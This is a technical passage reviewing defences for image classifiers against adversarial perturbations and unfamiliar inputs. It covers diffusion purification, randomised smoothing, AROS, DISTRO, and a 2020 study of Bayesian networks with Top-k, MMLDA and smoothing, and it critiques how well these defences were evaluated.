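Post-hoc detectors are easy to replace, but results in *HALO* suggest that a better one would do little to make up for weaker training. *HALO* tested its network with seven detectors. When both in-distribution and out-of-distribution inputs were attacked, the highest class probability gave an average AUROC of 61.8%, and the best detector, a generalised form of entropy, gave 62.7%. The choice mattered slightly more without an attack, when the same two detectors reached 89.9% and 91.1%.

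Outlier exposure was also used with the generalised entropy score, and its AUROC was zero under the same attack. The training method therefore matters far more here than the choice of detection score.

Some detectors that do well on ordinary networks lost their advantage on this robust one. One of them, based on relative Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an input's features lie from those of each familiar class, scored only 83.2% without an attack. It scored 59.6% under attack, which probably overstates its robustness because the attacker targeted the network's output probabilities and not the distance.

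### AROS: stability without outlier images

RATIO and HALO both depend on a collection of outliers that resembles the inputs the detector will receive. Mirzaei and Mathis try to avoid this dependence with AROS. They train a classifier adversarially on in-distribution images and remove its last layer, so that it outputs features for each image. They then fit a normal distribution to the features of each class and draw samples from regions where the density is very low. These samples serve as artificial outliers, so the method needs no outlier images.

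AROS then passes the features through a neural ordinary differential equation, a layer that treats them as the starting state $z(0)$ of a system that changes over time:

$$\frac{dz}{dt} = h(z)$$

An equilibrium is a state where $h(z) = 0$, so the system stays there. If all eigenvalues of the matrix of derivatives of $h$ at that point have negative real parts, the system returns to the equilibrium after a small disturbance. Mirzaei and Mathis train $h$ towards a condition that guarantees this, in which each diagonal entry of the matrix is negative and its absolute value exceeds the sum of the absolute values of the other entries in its row. A final layer keeps the equilibria for familiar inputs far from those for outliers. A small change to the features should then fade before it can affect the detector's decision.

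They report an AUROC under attack of 80.1% with CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and CIFAR-100 as the unfamiliar data, compared with 37.8% for earlier methods. With the two datasets exchanged, their method reached 67.0%, compared with 29.0%. In their comparison, which used 1,000 steps of PGD on both familiar and unfamiliar inputs with a perturbation limit of 8/255, no other method did better than guessing.

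These figures are surprisingly high compared with HALO's, which were 83.4% on the same pair of datasets with no attack and 48.9% with both kinds of input under attack. *HALO* does not include AROS in its comparison, so the two methods were not tested under the same conditions in that paper.

The stability theorem also guarantees less than the results might suggest, because it covers only disturbances to the features that are close enough to an equilibrium. It does not limit how far an attacker's small change to the pixels can move the features before they enter the stable layer. Protection at that stage still comes from ordinary adversarial training.

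Neural differential equations can also have vanishing gradients, which would weaken a gradient-based attack without making the detector safer. Mirzaei and Mathis used AutoAttack and an adaptive version of it as well as PGD, but an independent attack designed for the whole system would be a stronger test of the 80.1% figure.

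## Removing noise from the input before classifying

The defences described so far all train the classifier in a special way. Purification leaves the classifier as it is and tries to remove an attacker's changes from each image before it is classified. An engineer can therefore add it to a classifier that already works well, even one that belongs to someone else, such as a commercial image-recognition service.

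Purification is also not specific to one kind of attack, whereas adversarial training tends to protect mainly against the kind it uses. In *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, a 50-layer CIFAR-10 network trained against l-infinity attacks has 49.0% accuracy under those attacks, 19.2% under l2 attacks and 4.8% when the attacker slightly warps the image.

### Early denoisers

The first purifiers used ordinary image processing, such as JPEG compression and smoothing. Later ones used neural networks trained to turn attacked images back into clean ones. *Denoised Smoothing* (Salman, Sun and colleagues, 2020) notes that stronger attacks soon broke several of these defences. Two purifiers from 2018 and 2019 kept clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 95% and 94%, but their robust accuracy was only 9% and 15% against an attack that took the purifier into account. Simple filters still fail against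 attackers who account for them. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tested JPEG compression on images of web pages given to AI agents. Accuracy on attacked pages was 40.0% when the attacker did not know about the compression and 8.3% when the attacker did.

Niu, Yang and colleagues (2020) help to explain these failures in *On the Limitations of Denoising Strategies as Adversarial Defenses*. They attacked 10,000 ImageNet photographs with FGSM and then deleted a random share of each perturbation. A real denoiser could not do this so cleanly, because it has to estimate which part of the image is the perturbation. With perturbations limited to 8/255, deleting 80% of the perturbation raised accuracy only from 11% to 17%, compared with 79% on unaltered photographs.

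This is roughly as expected if the small changes to individual pixels add up. In that case, a fifth of a perturbation of 8/255 has about the same effect as a full perturbation of 1.6/255, and a perturbation of 1/255 had already reduced the network's accuracy to 16%. A denoiser therefore has to remove nearly all the perturbation without damaging the picture.

### Diffusion purification

*Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* introduced DiffPure, which cleans images with a diffusion model. The model learns to reverse the gradual addition of noise, and it needs no attacked images for training. DiffPure works in three steps:

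1. It adds Gaussian noise to the image, up to a chosen level $t^*$ between 0 (no noise) and 1 (almost pure noise).
2. It runs the learned denoising process backwards from $t^*$ to 0 in many small steps. Each step removes some noise and adds a little fresh randomness.
3. It passes the result to an ordinary classifier.

The first step turns the attacked image $x_a$ into

$$x(t^*) = \sqrt{\alpha(t^*)}\,x_a + \sqrt{1-\alpha(t^*)}\,z$$

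where $z$ is random noise with standard deviation 1, and $\alpha$ falls from 1 towards 0 as the noise level rises. With the usual noise schedule and pixel values between −1 and 1, a level of 0.1 multiplies the image by 0.95 and adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.32. A perturbation of 8/255 is only 0.06 on this scale, so the noise largely drowns it out.

The paper proves that the distributions of clean and attacked images become more alike as the noise level rises, which favours a high level. It also proves an upper bound on the distance between the purified image and the original, but this bound grows with the noise level. Too much noise erases the object along with the perturbation, and the diffusion model then has to generate a replacement.

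On CIFAR-10, a noise level of 0.075 gave 91.0% clean accuracy and 77.4% robust accuracy under an attack designed for purifiers. Raising the level to 0.1 lowered clean accuracy to 89.0% and raised robust accuracy to 81.4%. RobustBench's ordinary network of the same design has 94.8% clean accuracy, so purification lowers clean accuracy by about four to six points. As the noise level increased over a wider range, clean accuracy fell steadily, while robust accuracy rose and then fell.

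Under AutoAttack with a limit of 8/255, DiffPure had a robust accuracy of 70.6%, compared with 65.2% for the best network of the same design adversarially trained without extra data. That network's clean accuracy was also lower, at 87.5%. DiffPure seemed more accurate and more robust, without any change to the classifier.

### Why the first tests overestimated robustness

A gradient-based attack on a purified classifier must compute how each pixel affects the final output through both the purifier and the classifier. DiffPure runs its denoising network dozens of times per image, and storing all the intermediate results takes too much memory, so the first tests used shortcuts.

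DiffPure's own test used the adjoint method, which recovers the gradient by solving a second equation and needs little memory. The gradient is exact in theory, but in practice it depends on the accuracy of the numerical solver. Tests of other purifiers used BPDA, an approximation that can treat the purifier as if it left the image unchanged. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) finds that this approximation works fairly well for JPEG compression and simple filters, which change an image little, but poorly for diffusion models, which make larger structured changes even to clean images.

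Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, computed gradients directly through the purifier, or through a shortened version of it when memory ran out. These are the robust accuracies on CIFAR-10 at a limit of 8/255, in per cent:

| Purifier | Earlier way of computing gradients | Direct gradients |
|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 74.4 | 46.8 |
| GDMP (diffusion) | 75.6 | 24.1 |
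| ADP (a related generator) | 66.9 | 33.5 |
| DISCO (no diffusion) | 47.2 | 0.0 |

The 74.4% for DiffPure comes from Lee and Kim's own PGD attack with the adjoint method, so it differs from the 70.6% that the original paper reported under AutoAttack.

Randomness also contributed to the overestimate. The purifier draws new noise for each run, so a change to the input that causes a misclassification in one run may not cause one in the next. PGD with gradients averaged over many draws reduced DiffPure's accuracy to 46.8%, while AutoAttack, which was not made for defences with random components, reduced it only to 63.6%.

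Two later papers computed the gradient of the whole pipeline and reached similar conclusions. *ADBM* (2024) reports 90.5% clean accuracy and 45.8% robust accuracy for DiffPure. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) also finds that DiffPure and GDMP perform worse than originally claimed.

The weak tests also hid a trade-off. GDMP steers the denoising process so that its output stays similar to the input, which preserves the object but may preserve the perturbation too. Lee and Kim compared two similarity measures, mean squared error and structural similarity (SSIM), with no steering at all. All figures are percentages:

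| Steering | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, BPDA | Robust accuracy, direct gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.7 | 75.2 | 38.4 |
| Mean squared error | 90.0 | 75.6 | 24.1 |
| SSIM | 93.8 | 74.0 | 6.9 |

Steering raises clean accuracy by six points but removes most of the robustness, as measured by attacks that use direct gradients. Under BPDA, which approximates the gradients, robustness seems to fall very little.

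### Purification and adversarial training compared

DiffPure's other results changed less. Against l2 attacks with a limit of 0.5 on CIFAR-10, its robust accuracy was 79.5% in Lee and Kim's tests, about the same as originally reported. On ImageNet, robust accuracy fell from 40.9% to 38.7%, but the attack there took 20 steps instead of 200 and may have been too weak.

Lee and Kim also developed a better purifier. It cleans each image eight times, with little noise in the first rounds and more in the last, and combines ten such runs. On CIFAR-10 it reached 90.2% clean and 55.8% robust accuracy under l-infinity attacks. An adversarially trained network of the same design had lower clean accuracy, at 87.5%, but higher robust accuracy, at 63.4%. On ImageNet the purifier did better on both measures, with 70.7% clean and 42.2% robust accuracy, compared with 63.9% and 39.1% for adversarial training.

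In Lee and Kim's tests, purifying images before passing them to one adversarially trained classifier reduced its robust accuracy from 69.0% to 58.2% at a noise level of 0.1, and to 53.0% at 0.2. The original DiffPure paper had reported that combining the two defences increased robust accuracy.

### How much protection comes from randomness?

A purifier may protect a classifier by removing the perturbation or merely by being unpredictable. *PurSAMERE* (2026) reports tests that fix the purifier's random choices, so the attacker faces the same function every time. Robust accuracy was 16.8% for one diffusion purifier and 5.0% for a version with a less random denoising process. Real attackers usually cannot predict the random draws, so the attacker in these tests is unusually strong. But the results suggest that much of the protection comes from unpredictability.

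Unpredictability helps less if an attacker can try repeatedly. Suppose a purified classifier misclassifies an attacked image in 20% of random draws. Its average accuracy on that image is 80%, but an attacker who submits the image ten times has an 89% chance of causing at least one error. *FlowPure* (2025) therefore reports both the average accuracy over repeated submissions and a worst-case accuracy, in which a single error counts as a successful attack.

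*PurSAMERE* proposes a deterministic purifier. Across three settings of increasing purification strength, clean accuracy falls from 91.2% to 88.5% to 85.7%, while robust accuracy rises from 48.2% to 63.4% to 69.1%. These results would put it well ahead of DiffPure, but they need to be confirmed with a stronger attack because the test used BPDA, the approximation that had overstated the robustness of earlier purifiers.

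Purification can also reduce accuracy on unattacked images that differ slightly from the training data. *Diffusion or Non-Diffusion Adversarial Defenses* (2025) attributes this to diffusion purifiers pulling images back towards the training distribution, and finds them particularly sensitive to changes in colour. Purification can therefore reduce accuracy more in real use than on a standard clean test set.

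### Randomised smoothing

Re-evaluations of this kind are unnecessary when a defence comes with a proof. The majority vote in randomised smoothing turns any classifier $f$ into a smoothed one, $g$:

$$g(x) = \arg\max_c \; P\big(f(x+z) = c\big), \qquad z \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

Here $z$ is Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. The formula uses only the label $f$ gives each copy, so $f$ can even be a Bayesian network.

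Suppose $f$ gives the leading label to a share $p_A$ of the noisy copies and the runner-up to a share $p_B$. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* proves that no change with an l2 length below

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

can alter the winner. Here $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is the point below which a share $p$ of the standard normal distribution lies. With $\sigma = 0.5$, $p_A = 0.9$ and $p_B = 0.1$, the two values are 1.28 and −1.28, so $R = 0.64$.

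The proof is based on the worst-case classifier that could have produced these votes. With two classes, its decision boundary is flat and at right angles to the attacker's change. If 90% of the noisy copies fall on the "cat" side, the boundary lies 1.28 standard deviations from the centre of the noise. The attacker's change shifts all the noisy copies together, so a shift of 0.64 (1.28 standard deviations when $\sigma = 0.5$) moves the centre to the boundary and splits the vote evenly. Any smaller shift leaves "cat" with a majority.

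This guarantee covers smaller changes than the usual l-infinity tests allow. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, so changing each by the usual limit of 8/255 produces a total change with an l2 length of 1.74. A radius of 0.64 covers changes of just under 3/255 to every value.

More noise allows larger radii but makes the picture harder to recognise. On ImageNet, where a standard 50-layer network has about 76% accuracy, the best noise level for each radius gave these results:

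| l2 radius | Noise level $\sigma$ | Clean accuracy (%) | Certified accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 67 | 49 |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 57 | 37 |
| 2.0 | 0.50 | 57 | 19 |
| 3.0 | 1.00 | 44 | 12 |

Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the smoothed classifier labels correctly with a guarantee for at least the given radius.

Nobody can compute the vote shares exactly for a neural network, so the method estimates them from a sample of noisy copies. The guarantee uses a cautious lower estimate of $p_A$ and has a small chance of being wrong for a given image (0.1% in these experiments). Even if all 100,000 sampled copies receive the same label, the lower estimate stays just below 1, which limits the radius to about 3.8 times $\sigma$. Certifying one ImageNet image took 110 seconds.

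Prediction without a certificate needs far fewer copies, but the classifier abstains if the sample doesn't show clearly which label leads. With $\sigma = 0.25$ on ImageNet, it abstained on 12% of images with 100 copies, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000. An attacker can make the classifier abstain by pushing an image to the point where two labels are nearly tied. This may be almost as harmful as a mistake if a system depends on prompt answers.

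### A denoiser in front of a standard classifier

Smoothing works well only if $f$ can recognise very noisy images, and an ordinary classifier can't. Training $f$ on noisy images solves this, but gives up the advantage of leaving the classifier alone. Salman and colleagues instead put a denoiser $D$ in front of a fixed classifier and smooth the combination:

$$g(x) = \arg\max_c \; P\big(f(D(x+z)) = c\big)$$

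The denoiser only has to remove the Gaussian noise that the defender added, which is much easier than removing an unknown perturbation. If it does this badly, the vote becomes less decisive and the certified radius shrinks, but the guarantee remains valid.

Salman and colleagues trained denoisers either to match the original image pixel by pixel or to make the classifier give the denoised image the same label as the original. The second method worked better on CIFAR-10, but it normally requires access to the classifier's gradients. When these are unavailable, as with a commercial service, the engineer can train the denoiser on other classifiers and hope that it also works with the target classifier.

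The ImageNet results, in per cent, suggest that it largely does:

| 50-layer network | Clean (radius 0.5) | Certified (radius 0.5) | Clean (radius 1.0) | Certified (radius 1.0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no denoiser | 12 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Denoiser, no access to the classifier's gradients | 56 | 31 | 34 | 12 |
| Denoiser, full access | 60 | 33 | 38 | 14 |
| Trained on noisy images | 70 | 52 | 62 | 39 |

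At a radius of 0.5, a denoiser closes more than half the gap in certified accuracy between an ordinary network and one trained on noisy images. It does less well at a radius of 1.0, which needs more noise.

*Beyond Classification* (2025) describes a later version, diffusion denoised smoothing, which uses an existing diffusion model as the denoiser. The method sets the model's noise level so that $(1-\alpha_t)/\alpha_t = \sigma^2$, which matches the smoothing noise to the noise the model learned to remove. Neither the classifier nor the denoiser then needs to be trained.

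### What cleaning does to unfamiliar images

Mirzaei and Mathis warn that purification can make unfamiliar inputs look familiar. For example, when a diffusion model trained on animals and vehicles denoises a photograph of a house number, it may fill in lost detail with features of animals or vehicles. A detector that receives only the cleaned image would then lack the evidence that the original was unfamiliar.

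Franco, Korth and colleagues (2023), in *Diffusion Denoised Smoothing for Certified and Adversarial Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, provide one of the few tests that measure both clean accuracy and OOD detection with and without a denoiser. Their method, DISTRO, adds a diffusion denoiser to an earlier detector called ProoD. It combines two networks:

$$P(y \mid x) = P(y \mid x, \text{familiar})\,P(\text{familiar} \mid x) + \frac{1}{K}\big(1 - P(\text{familiar} \mid x)\big)$$

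A classifier trained with outlier exposure estimates the label assuming that the image is familiar, and a separate discriminator estimates the probability that it is. Suppose there are ten classes, the classifier gives "truck" 99%, and the discriminator gives only a 20% chance that the image is familiar. The final probability of "truck" is then 0.2 × 0.99 + 0.8 × 0.1, or about 28%, because an unfamiliar image is treated as equally likely to belong to any of the ten classes.

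DISTRO denoises only the classifier's input. The table compares ProoD and DISTRO, first with existing networks and then with networks that Franco and colleagues retrained using the same design and set of outliers. The AUROCs are averages over several unfamiliar datasets. For the last column, the attacker changed only the unfamiliar images, by up to 0.01 per pixel value on a scale from 0 to 1. All figures are percentages.

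| Familiar data and networks | Denoiser | Clean accuracy | AUROC, no attack | AUROC, unfamiliar images attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, existing | No | 95.46 | 98.72 | 64.22 |
| CIFAR-10, existing | Yes | 95.47 | 98.72 | 83.24 |
| CIFAR-10, retrained | No | 95.20 | 96.91 | 64.61 |
| CIFAR-10, retrained | Yes | 95.20 | 96.80 | 71.70 |
| CIFAR-100, existing | No | 76.79 | 90.90 | 43.81 |
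| CIFAR-100, existing | Yes | 76.78 | 90.89 | 62.77 |
| CIFAR-100, retrained | No | 77.77 | 89.47 | 49.16 |
| CIFAR-100, retrained | Yes | 77.73 | 88.90 | 51.89 |

The denoiser barely changes clean accuracy or detection when there is no attack, and it improves detection under attack in all four comparisons. Franco and colleagues explain that DISTRO denoises in a single step, which leaves an unfamiliar image largely intact. Repeated steps would give the diffusion model more chances to add content that wasn't in the image.

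These results are weaker evidence against Mirzaei and Mathis's warning than they seem, because DISTRO's discriminator receives the original image. Denoising therefore doesn't remove the information the discriminator uses, even if it makes the image resemble the classifier's training data.

In the tests without an attack, the denoiser also seems to have had very little noise to remove. With smoothing noise of 0.12, DISTRO's certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 82.8%, counting every radius above zero. If the certificates come from ordinary majority votes over noisy copies, the classifier can be right on at most about half the copies of the remaining 17% of images, so its accuracy on single copies at that noise level can't exceed about 92%. The reported clean accuracy of 95.5% must therefore come from a test with less noise, as the unchanged AUROC probably does.

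Another of their results suggests what more noise does. Franco and colleagues report a "guaranteed" l2 AUROC of 89.0% for DISTRO on CIFAR-10 with noise of 0.12. They compute it from an upper bound on confidence,

$$\sqrt{2/\pi}\;\Phi^{-1}(p) + p$$

where $p$ is the smoothed classifier's probability for its leading label. Images with $p$ of one half or less get a score of zero. They use this bound for both familiar and unfamiliar images, and it rises whenever $p$ rises, so it ranks images above one half exactly as $p$ does. The 89.0% is therefore close to an ordinary AUROC for unattacked images after noise and denoising, and says little about resistance to attack. It is about ten points below the 98.7% in the table. On CIFAR-100 the corresponding figure is 59.4%, compared with 90.9%.

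Some of this drop comes from the tied scores at zero, and some from the noise itself. The drop suggests that detection gets worse once there is enough noise for a useful certificate, but it does not show that the denoiser pulled unfamiliar images towards familiar ones.

The gains under attack are uncertain too. Franco and colleagues note that the randomness of diffusion makes standard attacks much less effective, the same problem that led to the overestimates for DiffPure. ProoD's discriminator provides a proven lower limit for the AUROC when an attacker changes unfamiliar images by up to 0.01. For the existing CIFAR-10 networks, the denoiser did not raise this limit, which was 59.6% without it and 59.5% with it. DISTRO's true worst-case AUROC therefore lies between 59.5% and 83.2%.

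If a denoiser has to alter unfamiliar images more than familiar ones, a detector could use the size of the correction as its uncertainty score. *FlowPure* tests a similar idea for attacked images. Its purifier moves an image step by step towards the clean data, and the size of the first step serves as a warning score. The paper calls these results preliminary, and they concern altered versions of familiar pictures, which lie very close to the originals. But a plain, smooth photograph of something unfamiliar might need less correction than a detailed picture of a familiar class, and the detector would then give the familiar picture the higher uncertainty score.

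## Three defences added to Bayesian networks: the Dublin study of 2020

Randomised smoothing works with any classifier, including a Bayesian network. In *Ramifications of Approximate Posterior Inference for Bayesian Deep Learning*, Mitros, Pakrashi and Mac Namee (2020) of University College Dublin added smoothing and two other defences to an ordinary network and two Bayesian ones. They measured clean accuracy, accuracy under attack and OOD detection for every combination. They knew of no earlier work on whether such defences help Bayesian networks detect OOD inputs.

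### Design

All the networks are WideResNet-28-10s, with CIFAR-10 as the familiar data. One is a standard network, and the other two are Bayesian, one using dropout sampling and the other SWAG. Without any defence, both Bayesian networks were better at OOD detection than the standard one. Dropout sampling raised the AUROC by 3 to 7 points and SWAG by 6 to 9, depending on the unfamiliar dataset.

Mitros and colleagues tested each network without a defence and then with each of these:

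- Randomised smoothing, with a vote over 55 noisy copies of each picture and noise with a standard deviation of 0.56. The classifier abstained when the vote was too close.
- Top-k, which keeps only the largest outputs of each layer.
- MMLDA (Max-Mahalanobis linear discriminant analysis), which trains the network to place each class near a fixed centre.

Adversarial training was not among the defences. The results therefore don't show what it does to a Bayesian network's accuracy or OOD detection.

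The attack was untargeted PGD with ten steps of 0.01 and a perturbation limit of 0.1. Mitros and colleagues do not state whether the limit is l-infinity or l2, or the scale of the pixel values. If it is an l-infinity limit on a scale from 0 to 1, it equals about 25/255, three times the usual limit. If they first divided the pixel values by their standard deviation, as is common, CIFAR-10 values would grow by a factor of about four and the limit would equal only about 6/255. Their robust accuracies are therefore hard to compare with those from other studies.

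To test OOD detection, the researchers used predictive entropy as the score and unaltered pictures as the unfamiliar inputs. These were bedroom scenes from LSUN and pictures from CIFAR-100 and SVHN. The researchers did not attack these pictures or measure the calibration of the defended networks.

### Top-k and MMLDA

Top-k comes from a 2020 paper by Xiao and colleagues, who called it k-winners-take-all. It replaces the usual activation function, which acts on each unit separately, with one that compares all the units in a layer:

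$$\phi_k(y)_j = \begin{cases} y_j & \text{if } y_j \text{ is among the } k \text{ largest entries of } y \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Suppose a layer outputs 3.0, 2.9 and 0.5, and $k$ is 1. The function passes on 3.0, 0 and 0. If a tiny change to the picture raises the second output to 3.1, the function passes on 0, 3.1 and 0, and the later layers receive a completely different signal. The gradient at the original picture does not reflect this change, because the second unit contributes nothing there. Xiao and colleagues intended top-k to protect a network by making its gradients useless to an attacker, so it is a deliberate form of gradient masking.

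MMLDA changes the training objective instead. Pang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Rethinking Softmax Cross-Entropy Loss for Adversarial Robustness*, describe it alongside a newer method of their own. Before training, the engineer chooses one centre $\mu_k$ for each class in the space of the network's internal features. All the centres have the same length, and the smallest angle between any two is as large as possible. With ten classes, every pair is about 96 degrees apart. The network turns a picture into features $z$ and computes its probabilities from the distances to the centres:

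$$p(y = k \mid x) = \frac{\exp\left(-\tfrac{1}{2}\|z-\mu_k\|^2\right)}{\sum_l \exp\left(-\tfrac{1}{2}\|z-\mu_l\|^2\right)}$$

Training minimises the usual classification loss on these probabilities. This loss depends only on how much closer $z$ is to the right centre than to the others, so training can keep reducing it by moving the features far beyond the centre. The newer method, the Max-Mahalanobis centre (MMC) loss, is $\tfrac{1}{2}\|z-\mu_y\|^2$, which pulls the features towards the centre itself.

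Mitros and colleagues call their defence MMLDA but cite the paper that introduced MMC. The one setting they report fits both methods, so it is unclear which loss they used.

### Results

All figures are percentages. The AUROCs are for unaltered pictures, and the undefended ones come from the first part of the same study.

| Network | Defence | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | AUROC, CIFAR-100 | AUROC, SVHN | AUROC, LSUN |
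|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | None | 95.06 | 1.15 | 86.27 | 89.72 | 88.83 |
| Standard | Top-k | 94.52 | 11.41 | 90.59 | 91.20 | 92.42 |
| Standard | MMLDA | 95.18 | 45.71 | 99.87 | 99.74 | 99.93 |
| Standard | Smoothing | 86.25 | 62.65 | 62.91 | 42.62 | 61.94 |
| Dropout | None | 96.22 | 1.94 | 89.92 | 96.25 | 92.04 |
| Dropout | Top-k | 94.43 | 7.28 | 90.45 | 92.62 | 92.39 |
| Dropout | MMLDA | 95.21 | 47.90 | 99.24 | 99.75 | 99.67 |
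| Dropout | Smoothing | 86.98 | 88.85 | 69.33 | 63.22 | 69.10 |
| SWAG | None | 96.53 | 0.55 | 91.89 | 98.62 | 95.12 |
| SWAG | Top-k | 91.73 | 0.79 | 84.72 | 94.61 | 89.81 |
| SWAG | MMLDA | 91.30 | 47.95 | 79.78 | 84.56 | 81.72 |
| SWAG | Smoothing | 79.68 | 36.80 | 60.21 | 66.48 | 61.23 |

Bayesian averaging gave no useful protection on its own. The attack reduced the accuracy of all three undefended networks from 95–97% to below 2%.

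Smoothing lowered clean accuracy to between 80% and 87% and harmed OOD detection far more. With SVHN as the unfamiliar data, the AUROC fell from 89.72% to 42.62% for the standard network and from 98.62% to 66.48% for SWAG. An AUROC below 50% means that the smoothed standard network was usually more certain about house numbers than about the animals and vehicles it had learned. Some loss is to be expected, because heavy noise hides the detail that distinguishes familiar pictures from unfamiliar ones. Franco and colleagues' detector also seemed to get worse with more noise, though by much less at their lower noise level.

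MMLDA raised the AUROC above 99% for the standard network and dropout sampling but lowered it by 12 to 14 points for SWAG, which had been the best detector without a defence. Top-k also helped the standard network and harmed SWAG. With either defence, SWAG lost about five points of clean accuracy, while the other networks lost less than two. Mitros and colleagues do not explain why SWAG reacts differently. They give one figure for each combination of network and defence, with no spread over repeated training runs, so poor training of the SWAG networks could have produced the same results.

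The AUROC of 99.87% for the standard network with MMLDA is suspiciously high. One of the hundred classes in CIFAR-100 is pickup trucks, which look much like CIFAR-10's cars and trucks. If the network were as certain about pickup trucks as about a typical CIFAR-10 picture, its AUROC could not exceed 99.5%, even with perfect detection of the other 99 classes. Mitros and colleagues attribute another method's weak result to overlap between the two datasets' classes. The MMLDA figure needs independent replication before anyone relies on it.

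### Smoothed accuracy and abstentions

The smoothed dropout network scored 88.85% on attacked pictures and 86.98% on clean ones. An attacker can always leave a picture unchanged, so a competent attack should not raise accuracy. The increase suggests that the attack was not aimed at the smoothed classifier.

Abstentions complicate this comparison. The smoothed dropout network abstained on 13.39% of clean pictures and 17.98% of attacked ones. Mitros and colleagues give abstentions as a share of the whole test set, but under attack accuracy and abstentions add up to 106.83%. The accuracy therefore can't be a share of all pictures. If it is instead a share of the pictures that the classifier answered, these are the shares of all pictures that each smoothed network answered correctly, in per cent:

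| Smoothed network | Clean | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 75.0 | 45.3 |
| Dropout | 75.3 | 72.9 |
| SWAG | 63.5 | 29.1 |

On this reading, accuracy no longer rises under attack, but the smoothed dropout network loses only 2.4 points, while the undefended one lost 94. The most likely reason is still that the attack was badly aimed. Mitros and colleagues do not report averaging gradients over draws of the noise or the weights, which a fair attack on a randomised classifier must do.

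Counting abstentions as failures also changes the ranking of the defences. The Dublin study concluded that smoothing protected best, followed by MMLDA. After the recalculation, smoothing is clearly ahead only for dropout. For the standard network, smoothing and MMLDA are about equal, at 45.3% and 45.7%, and for SWAG, MMLDA leads by 48.0% to 29.1%.

Many of the abstentions probably come from using only 55 copies. When only two labels compete, the leading one needs at least 41 of the 55 votes to pass the usual statistical test at the 0.1% error rate that Mitros and colleagues chose. They acknowledge that smoothing might do better with more prediction time.

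Having so few votes also weakens the guarantee, which is the main reason to use smoothing. If all 55 copies receive the same label, the cautious estimate of that label's true share is $0.001^{1/55}$, or about 0.88. With noise of 0.56, the certified l2 radius is then about 0.66. If the attack used an l-infinity limit of 0.1, it could change all 3,072 colour values by that amount, giving a total l2 length of 5.5. On the same pixel scale, no certificate from these settings could have covered such an attack. The accuracies under attack are therefore empirical and depend on how good the attack was.

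### Stronger attacks on Top-k and MMLDA

*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) tested thirteen defences from leading machine-learning conferences, including Top-k and MMC, the successor to MMLDA. Nearly all the papers proposing these defences had included attacks meant to be adaptive, but stronger attacks by Tramèr and colleagues substantially reduced the accuracy of all thirteen. Tramèr and colleagues released their results in February 2020, about six months before the Dublin group presented its study at the workshop.

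For Top-k, they used the original CIFAR-10 networks and limited perturbations to 8/255 in the l-infinity norm. Xiao and colleagues had reported 13.1% robust accuracy with Top-k alone and 50.0% with Top-k and adversarial training. A PGD attack with 400 steps made little steady progress because the loss jumped after changes as small as 0.1% of the pixel range.

Tramèr and colleagues got round the jumps by computing gradients at 20,000 randomly perturbed copies of the picture at each step and following the average, which reveals the broad slope beneath the jumps. After 100 steps, accuracy was 0% for the network with Top-k alone and 0.16% for the one that was also adversarially trained. Adversarial training by itself keeps a good deal of robustness, so adding Top-k had made the network less robust. This is probably because the attack used during training could not find strong adversarial examples,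 so the network never learned to resist them.

Top-k's reported robust accuracy of 52.4% fell to 7.4% in RobustBench's tests. Its accuracy was only 1% to 11% in the Dublin study, even though the attack there, ten steps of PGD, was weaker.

MMLDA appeared much stronger in the Dublin study, with 46% to 48% accuracy under attack. But Pang and colleagues had already reported lower figures. At a limit of 8/255, their MMLDA network had 16.5% accuracy under ten steps of PGD aimed at any wrong label, and at most 1% when the attack aimed at a particular one. A targeted attack has fewer ways to succeed, so it should not reduce accuracy more than an untargeted one if both work properly. The gap suggests that the untargeted attack, the kind used in Dublin, did not optimise the loss well.

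MMC did better in the same experiments, with 36.0% accuracy after ten untargeted steps and 24.8% after fifty. Tramèr and colleagues found that its highest logit was typically near 0 and the others near −200. With gaps this large, the softmax gives almost all the probability to one class, and the usual attack loss becomes hard to optimise. Dividing the logits by a large constant cut accuracy under attack from 24% to 18%.

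They then dropped the softmax. The classifier picks the class whose centre is nearest to the features, so the attack minimised the squared distance $\|z-\mu_i\|^2$ to the centre of each wrong class $i$ in turn. At a perturbation limit of 0.031, accuracy fell below 0.5%. Better attacks had therefore reduced accuracy to 1% or less, whichever loss the Dublin group used. Neither test covered the group's Bayesian versions, but averaging over weights gave the undefended networks almost no protection.

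Another weakness of the Dublin attack is that it is short. Its ten steps of 0.01 add up to exactly the limit of 0.1, so a pixel that starts at its original value reaches the limit only if every step moves it in the same direction. Tramèr and colleagues criticised the same ratio of total step length to limit in the tests of another defence, an ensemble trained to give diverse predictions. Tripling the step size reduced that ensemble's accuracy from 48% to 26%, and using 250 steps reduced it to 10%. Repeated runs and a different type of attack brought it to zero.

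### Recognising attacked pictures

Mitros and colleagues also asked whether predictive entropy can separate attacked CIFAR-10 pictures from clean ones. This differs from OOD detection, because the attacked pictures still show familiar classes. These are the AUROCs in per cent:

| Defence | Standard | Dropout | SWAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.67 | 36.54 | 73.81 |
| Top-k | 99.83 | 99.83 | 98.90 |
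| MMLDA | 53.15 | 85.65 | 70.38 |
| Smoothing | 62.68 | 57.06 | 48.29 |

The undefended standard network was usually more certain about attacked pictures than about clean ones. SWAG misclassified nearly every attacked picture too, but it was often uncertain about them, so a system that rejects uncertain inputs would catch some of its mistakes. Mitros and colleagues' claim that the defences dramatically improve this kind of detection holds for the standard network and dropout sampling but not for SWAG, where both MMLDA and smoothing made it worse.

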